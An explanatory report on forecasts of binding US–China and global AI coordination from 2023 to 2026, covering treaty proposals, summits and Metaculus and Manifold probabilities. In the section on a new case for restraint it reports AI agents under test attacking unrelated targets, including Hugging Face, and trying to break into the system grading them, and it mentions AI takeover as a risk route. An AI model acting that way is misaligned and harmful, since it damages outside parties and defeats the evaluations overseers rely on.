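# How Likely Is Binding Global Coordination on AI? Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

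## What counts as binding AI coordination and how its probability is estimated

Most of what governments have agreed on artificial intelligence is voluntary. A binding agreement, unlike a declaration or a pledge, creates obligations under international law. Some researchers want states to use one to restrain frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The most demanding version, a strong regime, would bind states including the United States and China to limits on frontier AI development, with verification and enforcement. Since 2023, forecasting websites, betting markets, expert panels and individual researchers have estimated the probability of such agreements. Their estimates differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they answer different questions.

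The probability of binding coordination matters because a strong regime could lower many AI risks together. Estimates of total AI risk often add up separate routes to catastrophe, such as a takeover by AI systems whose goals diverge from their makers' intentions, an engineered pandemic, or a war between rival AI powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a halt to frontier development mainly to prevent a takeover, but argues that it would also reduce geopolitical instability, mass unemployment and misuse. If this is right, one development would weaken all the routes at once, and adding them up as if they were unrelated overstates the total. The correction is trivial if the chance of such a regime is 2%, but large if it is 40%.

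### The ladder of outcomes

"Coordination on AI" covers at least six outcomes, here from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | What governments undertake | Hold on frontier AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint declaration | A shared statement of concern or principle | None in law |
| Official dialogue | Government-to-government talks, perhaps with a joint statement | None, unless the talks lead to something firmer |
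| Binding treaty without limits on frontier AI | Legal duties about the effects and uses of AI | Indirect at most |
| Transparency treaty | A duty to disclose large training runs | Other states learn of a run but cannot stop it |
| Treaty that controls or monitors development | Outside checks on training, in some versions with a power to pause it | Real, and dependent on the inspectors' powers |
| Enforced moratorium | A halt to training or deployment above a threshold, with penalties | Direct |

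The 2023 Bletchley Park declaration is the least binding form of coordination. Manifold (2026), a website where people bet play money on future events, has a market on whether official US–China talks will commit both governments to a shared technical safety benchmark. In the market's April 2026 description, even that commitment counts as a significant escalation of cooperation.

Transparency rules have a domestic model in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that make up training). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals published since 2023 and proposes a treaty that goes a step beyond transparency. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, security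 and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The thresholds in the reviewed proposals run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so two treaties that both "regulate large training runs" could cover very different sets of runs.

The order is only rough. A benchmark from official talks might change AI companies' behavior more than a ratified human rights treaty would. States could also impose a moratorium through matching national laws, without a treaty.

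### A binding treaty that leaves frontier development alone

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires each party to keep activities throughout the life of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must also report on what it has done and set up its own independent oversight body.

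Article 3 excludes most of what a treaty on frontier AI would need to cover. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model in training is not yet available for use, so a company could carry out a training run of any size without the convention applying.

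The convention regulates private companies less strictly than public authorities. A party may either apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The European Union and Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, calls the national-security clause a blanket exemption and notes that it applies regardless of the type of entity doing the work. It would presumably also cover a private laboratory under a security contract.

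The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page, an official status table, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and China is not listed. To enter into force, the convention needs five consents to be bound, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more consents, including at least three from member states. If the last of those arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

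### Signing a treaty and being party to it

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Signing a treaty usually meets neither condition. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that when a treaty requires ratification, signing authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process. Signing also obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, after it has had time to obtain domestic approval and pass the necessary laws. The Council of Europe convention has 21 signatories but, by this definition, no parties.

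Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit probabilities, think the United States and China are more likely to sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" than to be party to one. Between August and October 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page showed a 26% chance that the two countries would sign such a treaty before 2030 and a 40% chance before 2035, based on 26 forecasters. The chances that they would be party to one were 16% and 25%, based on 22 forecasters (Metaculus, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024).

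The gap could be noise because the samples are so small, and the two groups may have included different people. But it is in the expected direction, and earlier snapshots show a bigger one. For 2035, Metaculus showed 30% for being party to an agreement in October 2024, while in January 2025 Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed 59% for signature, from 19 forecasters. Reporting the signature figure as the chance of a binding agreement therefore overstates that chance considerably.

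### The top of the ladder: MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published the draft by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. The draft is about as binding as a written proposal gets. The United States and China would lead a coalition as the first members of its executive council. Other states would join, some under pressure.

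The draft's central rule bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Some existing models were trained with more compute than the cap allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones at that scale.

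A cap on computation requires knowing where the chips are. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would use supply-chain records, power consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers to look for existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Anyone holding more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

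The draft also restricts research, which its own proponents describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 81 times less (3^4) in four years, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close to the level below which computation is not monitored. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Limiting research instead requires them to keep track of the people able to do it, whose number the draft puts in the thousands or tens of thousands.

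Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project that breaks the ban. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse. They also say that the political will for a halt does not exist. Their fallback is a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds stronger commitments later.

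### Outcome, parties and deadline

A statement such as "there is a 25% chance of an AI treaty" conveys almost no information unless it specifies the outcome, the states involved and the deadline.

Definitions of binding coordination can easily overlook which states must take part. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP that would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two states with no AI industry could bring it into effect. The Manifold market *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* concerns another strict proposal and resolves yes if a single state ratifies by the end of 2030, so a high probability there would not imply any restraint on American or Chinese laboratories. Even when the leading countries do take part, Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China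 might gain only about six months before the next competitor caught up, and a US–China pact without global enforcement a couple of years.

Deadlines matter just as much. The same crowd gave both the 16% and 25% forecasts for being party to a treaty, on the same page. The forecasts differ only because the second allows five more years.

Forecasters define what counts as binding coordination in resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question resolves yes or no. For example, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gave a 23% chance in March 2026 of a moratorium by the end of 2033. To resolve yes, the moratorium must halt or strictly limit development, apply to frontier systems, and be enforced through measures such as chip controls or inspections. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all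 adopt it, or a smaller coalition must adopt it and commit to enforcing it against everyone else with sanctions and credible threats of escalation.

An American-led bloc threatening China would therefore count, as would coordinated national policies without a treaty. Only part of the 23% is the probability of a strong regime, and the price doesn't show how much. The Metaculus wording is loose in a different way, because a treaty that "controls or monitors" development might only collect reports on training runs.

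### How forecasters arrive at a number

**Crowd platforms** pool many people's probabilities. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up, and a scoring rule rewards users for stating what they believe. Metaculus combines the entries into a community prediction, the median forecast with recent entries weighted more heavily. A few extreme guesses have little effect on a median, but a handful of newcomers can still move it when only 22 people have answered. Feedback is also slow. The question on being party to a treaty opened in March 2024 and runs to 2040, and so far only its 2025 deadline has passed. That deadline provided little feedback because the crowd had put the chance at 1%.

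**Prediction markets** use a price instead of a stated probability. Traders buy shares that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, so a share trading at 23% of that sum implies a probability of about 23%. Manifold uses play money, while Kalshi uses dollars. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to correct a bad price, but that incentive is weaker when the question runs until 2033 and their stake is locked up until then.

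**Expert panels** are groups chosen by organisers, who ask every member the same questions and usually report the median answer. Some organisers choose people for their knowledge of the subject, while others choose superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate. Metaculus has a similar group, the Pro Forecasters, who come from the top 2% of the platform's users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022). The choice of panel can affect the answer, because treaty specialists may never have had their forecasts scored and good forecasters may know little about arms control.

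**Reasoning from past treaties** starts from a reference class, a set of earlier cases similar enough to serve as a guide. The researcher counts how often states reached and kept comparable agreements, then adjusts for how AI differs. Most of the disagreement is about which cases to include, though the usual candidates are the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, the speaker uses such precedents to show that the proposed measures have been tried before, without claiming that they would be easy. The speaker also thinks one difference favours agreement, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. This would make agreement more likely only if governments believed it.

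Any of these methods can also produce a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event if another happens. On Metaculus, 11 forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by the chance of the condition. If a ban or sale had a 50% chance, for example, the probability of a treaty would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%. A ban and a treaty could both depend on general relations between the two countries, so the gap between the forecasts does not prove that a ban would make a treaty less likely. The condition came true and no treaty followed, so Metaculus resolved the first question as no and annulled the second, leaving the 5% forecast unscored.

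## AI diplomacy from Bletchley in 2023 to Shenzhen in 2026

Forecasters had few diplomatic developments to react to. Between November 2023 and November 2026, the United States and China both endorsed two summit declarations, discussed human control over military decisions and, by the American account, agreed to hold talks on AI. Their coordination did not go beyond official dialogue.

| Date | Outcome | United States | China | Place on the ladder |
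| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Joint declaration |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Signed | Did not sign | Joint declaration |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed | Joint declaration |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Signed | Joint declaration |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Joint declaration |
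| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Announced in writing | No immediate comment | Official dialogue |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen talks on guardrails and military AI | Described orally | Published a general line on human control | Short of a joint declaration |

The table leaves out promises by AI companies, because governments undertake nothing in them.

### Bletchley and Seoul

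Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warned that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It expressed most concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue aims its makers did not intend.

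The commitments were much weaker than the warning. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, study them together and write their own national policies, and accepted that these policies might differ. They did not agree to any thresholds or inspections. On the second day a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies, which did not include China, backed government testing of new models before and after release.

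South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. In a separate statement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to define when a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the following summit in France. China did not sign either text.

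Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised more than the governments did. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This resembles a conditional moratorium, but each company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and faces no penalty for ignoring it.

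### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The one substantive result under President Biden came on 16 November 2024, when he and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

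The statement does not limit AI development and would be very hard to verify. An inspector who could confirm that a person gives the launch order would not know how much that person relies on software to detect an attack or recommend a response. But the two governments published matching language on a specific subject, which they did not manage to do in 2026.

### Paris

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its agenda covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

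About sixty countries, including China, signed the closing Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Their priorities included jobs, energy use, wider access to AI and less concentrated markets. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not repeat the warning of catastrophic harm and adopted none of the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

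US Vice President JD Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He acknowledged that safety concerns would not disappear but wanted governments to focus on the opportunity.

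The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign, but for different reasons, though observers often treat the two refusals as one event. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. It said it agreed with much of the rest, and it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. The US government published no detailed explanation, so Vance's speech is the best guide to its thinking. Britain wanted the text to cover at least one kind of risk more fully, while the United States objected to international regulation as such.

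The Paris summit can be read as the point where governments abandoned safety. The summit's title changed, the language about catastrophic risk disappeared, the planned thresholds came to nothing, and the United States, home to the leading AI companies, told other governments to stop worrying. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity at the time.

The other reading is that Paris widened an agenda that had been too narrow, while specialists continued safety work elsewhere. Most countries have no frontier AI company, and access, jobs and energy give them a reason to take part. The agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul. Days before the Paris summit, an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Governments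 also kept testing models after Paris.

The second reading is right about technical work but less convincing about diplomacy. Scientists can study a risk and test for it without any agreement between states, but a strong regime needs leaders who are willing to negotiate over the risk, and in Paris the American government was not. Paris still ranks no lower than Bletchley on the ladder, because neither summit limited frontier development, but governments did lose a shared warning and some momentum.

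### Security, standards and the race with China

U.S. policy had changed before the summit began. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rule for large training runs, and then issued Executive Order 14179. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the new order required officials to terminate the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models.

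Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as ending the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and began assessing foreign systems.

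Both governments kept evaluating frontier models under the new names, so the names are better evidence of how each government wanted to justify safety work than of an end to it. "Security" suggests protecting the country and "standards" suggests helping its industry, and a government can pursue either goal without an agreement with a rival.

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, described the United States as being in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the US administration believed a hands-off policy would best secure victory over China. The plan called for exporting American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for government evaluation of national-security risks in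 frontier models.

Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The United States had just promised to resist China's influence in international institutions. Li's proposal included neither inspections of Chinese laboratories nor a cap on training.

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including both the United States and China. The text deals mainly with access, economic development and voluntary cooperation on trustworthy AI, and its warnings are far milder than Bletchley's. It requires little of its signatories, which made it easy for many countries to endorse. The American delegation endorsed it while telling the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

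### A new case for restraint

American policy became more cautious in mid-2026. According to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump signed an executive order that restored a form of government review for powerful models before release. A May draft would have given the government 90 days, but the signed version allowed 30, after objections from industry, including from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. As a national measure, the order required nothing of China.

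In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

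The statement's signatories asked for the means to slow down later, if governments and companies decided to. They did not call for a pause or promise to slow their own work. The statement was unusual because of who signed it: Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever added in a personal comment that the idea works only if countries do it internationally, and that a bad version could make matters worse.

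That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic and Meta disclosed less severe incidents of their own. For some governments, these incidents were a warning event, an accident or discovery that makes them take AI risk more seriously.

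### What company leaders promised in September

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September 2026, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the danger to humanity. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other three leading laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details still had to be worked out.

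The commitments were much smaller than the industry slowdown described in that evening's headlines. Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic promised to do this on its own.
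2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, partly because competitors who coordinate may break antitrust law.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

Altman said OpenAI would match the first step, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Musk and Hassabis gave support in principle. Nobody announced a cap on training, a delay to a particular model or a figure for how much slower progress should be. Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting training, and Altman expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be.

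Still, the promise that companies did make is relevant to a treaty, because an agreed limit on the pace of AI development is worth little if nobody can see inside the laboratories. Amodei called the evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. They had started work at Anthropic by November, but the company can withdraw their access. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that independent auditing remains voluntary and under company control until companies settle and publish the measures.

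Amodei also ranked the international agreements he could imagine from easiest to hardest, and his ranking fits the ladder fairly well. The easiest is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A treaty containing this ban would bind states without limiting frontier development. Next is testing before release, possibly through a global standards body, which would be a mild form of outside monitoring. Third is a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves, which would be a real control on development. The hardest is "full pacing", in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of progress, and it is the closest of the four to an enforced moratorium.

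He argues that under the speed limit, each side would give up little strategic advantage, and might gain a lot of safety, by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. The comparison depends on inspectors being able to measure the speed of AI research, which is much harder to see than a missile.

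China is the main obstacle in Amodei's account. Berkowitz quotes his warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. That seems to leave little room, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. Sacks challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was an attempt at regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to suit themselves, or election-season manipulation.

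Other critics objected to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company asking to set the pace was already in the lead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, feared that a few laboratories in one country would write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought a slowdown was possible in theory but called the necessary cooperation between governments and companies "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

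Amodei (2026) afterwards called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposed domestic legislation instead, including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

### The UN General Assembly

Governments discussed AI at the United Nations in the week of 21 September. On Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for common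 testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

This account comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. He welcomed the speeches but wanted countries to act immediately through licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. Later that month, a group of heads of state issued another joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

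All of this belongs on the lowest rung. The 22-country declaration shows that restraint had support among governments, but Finland and Norway do not host the companies they want to restrain. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) had argued the week before that the industry's warnings warranted urgent international legal efforts. The most definite treaty proposal of the month concerned autonomous weapons. Ministers and UN officials at a New York forum urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument in November, but such a treaty would restrict a military use of AI, not the training of frontier models.

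### The dialogue, the incident channel and the White House accord

Trump had rejected global rules on the Tuesday, and by the Friday he had a bilateral arrangement with Xi, who was in Washington on a state visit. The White House recorded it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the talks concern only systems beyond human ability.

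People compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a crisis, for instance if one country's AI agents break into the other's networks without orders, but it does not make the accident less likely. The fact sheet did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Beijing did not immediately comment on the American account, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), though Xi had said during the visit that the technology must develop under human control.

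Even so, this was the high point of US–China coordination in the period. Unlike a summit declaration, a standing dialogue gives officials somewhere to negotiate a firmer agreement.

Four days later, on 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its layers limits the speed of development.

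Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The signatories accepted that laws might eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei considered the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility. No foreign government took part, so the accord has no place on the ladder, even if it improves safety inside the companies.

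### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" and adds that the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to the Chinese account, both countries should always keep AI under human control.

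The most specific claim came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

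Bessent's version goes well beyond the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments put the Lima commitment in writing, and neither did so in Shenzhen. The scope is also uncertain. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the understanding as applying to major military decisions, while Bessent's wording has no such limit. Neither side has explained how it would work in practice. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that somebody approved the system months earlier.

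The rest of the meeting also gives reasons for doubt. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the leaders met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging while their disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

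Trump's positions may be less contradictory than they look, because a president can oppose worldwide rules and still want a narrow arrangement with the one rival whose AI he fears. That might be easier to reach than a treaty among 190 countries. But by December 2026, the two governments had published no text for such an arrangement.

### What had been legally agreed by December 2026

No binding agreement limited frontier AI development, and none on any aspect of AI bound both the United States and China. The only binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe convention, still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force. Some domestic laws bind companies, notably the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but a state or bloc can change its own laws without breaking a commitment to others.

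International law does not require an agreement to be in writing, so the Shenzhen understanding could in principle be binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written treaties but leaves open the legal force of oral agreements, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to a spoken assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. The legal force of the Shenzhen understanding depends on whether the leaders meant to create an obligation and on what they promised. Neither government has claimed that the understanding created an obligation, and their accounts differ too much to show what it would be.

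## Crowd forecasts and prediction markets

Forecasters mostly expect no binding agreement on AI between the United States and China by the end of the decade. On Metaculus, the latest probabilities that the two countries will conclude a treaty or agreement on AI development before 2030 range from 5% to 16%, depending on the question's wording. For 2035, they range from 25% to 36%. Prices on betting sites also vary, but most carry little information because so few people trade on the subject.

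### Questions that have already come due

Several early questions have resolved, nearly all as no. One asked whether the two countries would be party to a treaty. Its first deadline passed on 1 January 2025, and Metaculus gave the crowd a baseline score of 98.2. On that scale, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and complete certainty in the right answer scores 100. Somebody who knew nothing about AI but answered 1% because treaties take years to negotiate would have scored about the same as the crowd, 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.99) ≈ 98.5.

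Other questions were about the results of the Bletchley summit. Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit* drew 43 forecasters and resolved as no because the participants had not made "concrete and meaningful commitments" to advance safety. In *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, Metaculus user RyanBeck (2023) asked how many of the companies that published safety policies before Bletchley would say by the end of 2024 that they intended to follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct. Between one and three did.

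Two Metaculus questions about actual limits also resolved as no. The US government did not restrict computing power before 2026 (*US restricts compute before 2026?*), and leading companies did not hold back their models by then (*3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*). Forecasters had also estimated when AI would reach certain milestones with and without these limits. Twelve people expected AI systems that can develop AI software in April 2027 without the US restrictions and in July 2028 with them. Fifteen people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) in April 2028 if the companies did not hold back and in May 2030 if they did.

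These small crowds associated limits on computing power with a delay of 15 to 25 months. That figure may understate the limits' effect, because a government may impose them in response to unusually fast progress. Metaculus annulled the later dates, so it will not score the forecasts for them.

### Being party to a treaty and signing one

These are the readings since 2024 for Metaculus' two questions about a US–China treaty on AI development.

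| Date of reading | What must happen | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Party to it | 20% | 30% | 37% | – |
| December 2024 | Sign it | 35% | 58% | 70% | – |
| January 2025 | Sign it | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| July 2025 | Party to it | 19% | 30% | 40% | – |
| August–October 2025 | Party to it | 16% | 25% | – | 22 |
| August–October 2025 | Sign it | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |
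| June 2026 | Sign it | 12% | 36% | 45% | 31 |

Metaculus's forecast for being party to a treaty has been fairly steady. For the 2030 deadline, it slipped from 20% in October 2024 to 16% about a year later. The forecast for signature by 2030 fell much further, from 35% in December 2024 to 12% in June 2026. Part of that fall is time decay, the drop in probability that comes only from having less time left.

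The June 2026 row is very probably, but not certainly, in the right place. Metaculus listed those figures under the short title "US-China AI Treaty", which could refer to either question, but the number of comments and the order of the deadlines match the signature question.

Ratification is the obvious explanation for the gap between the two forecasts. If countries normally sign a treaty before they become party to it, dividing the forecast for becoming party by the forecast for signing gives the crowd's implied chance that both countries, having signed, would become party in time. In late 2024 that chance was 57% for 2030 (20 ÷ 35), 52% for 2035 and 53% for 2040. The figures Metaculus displayed between August and October 2025 give about 62% for both 2030 and 2035.

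Rates like these are believable because an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it.

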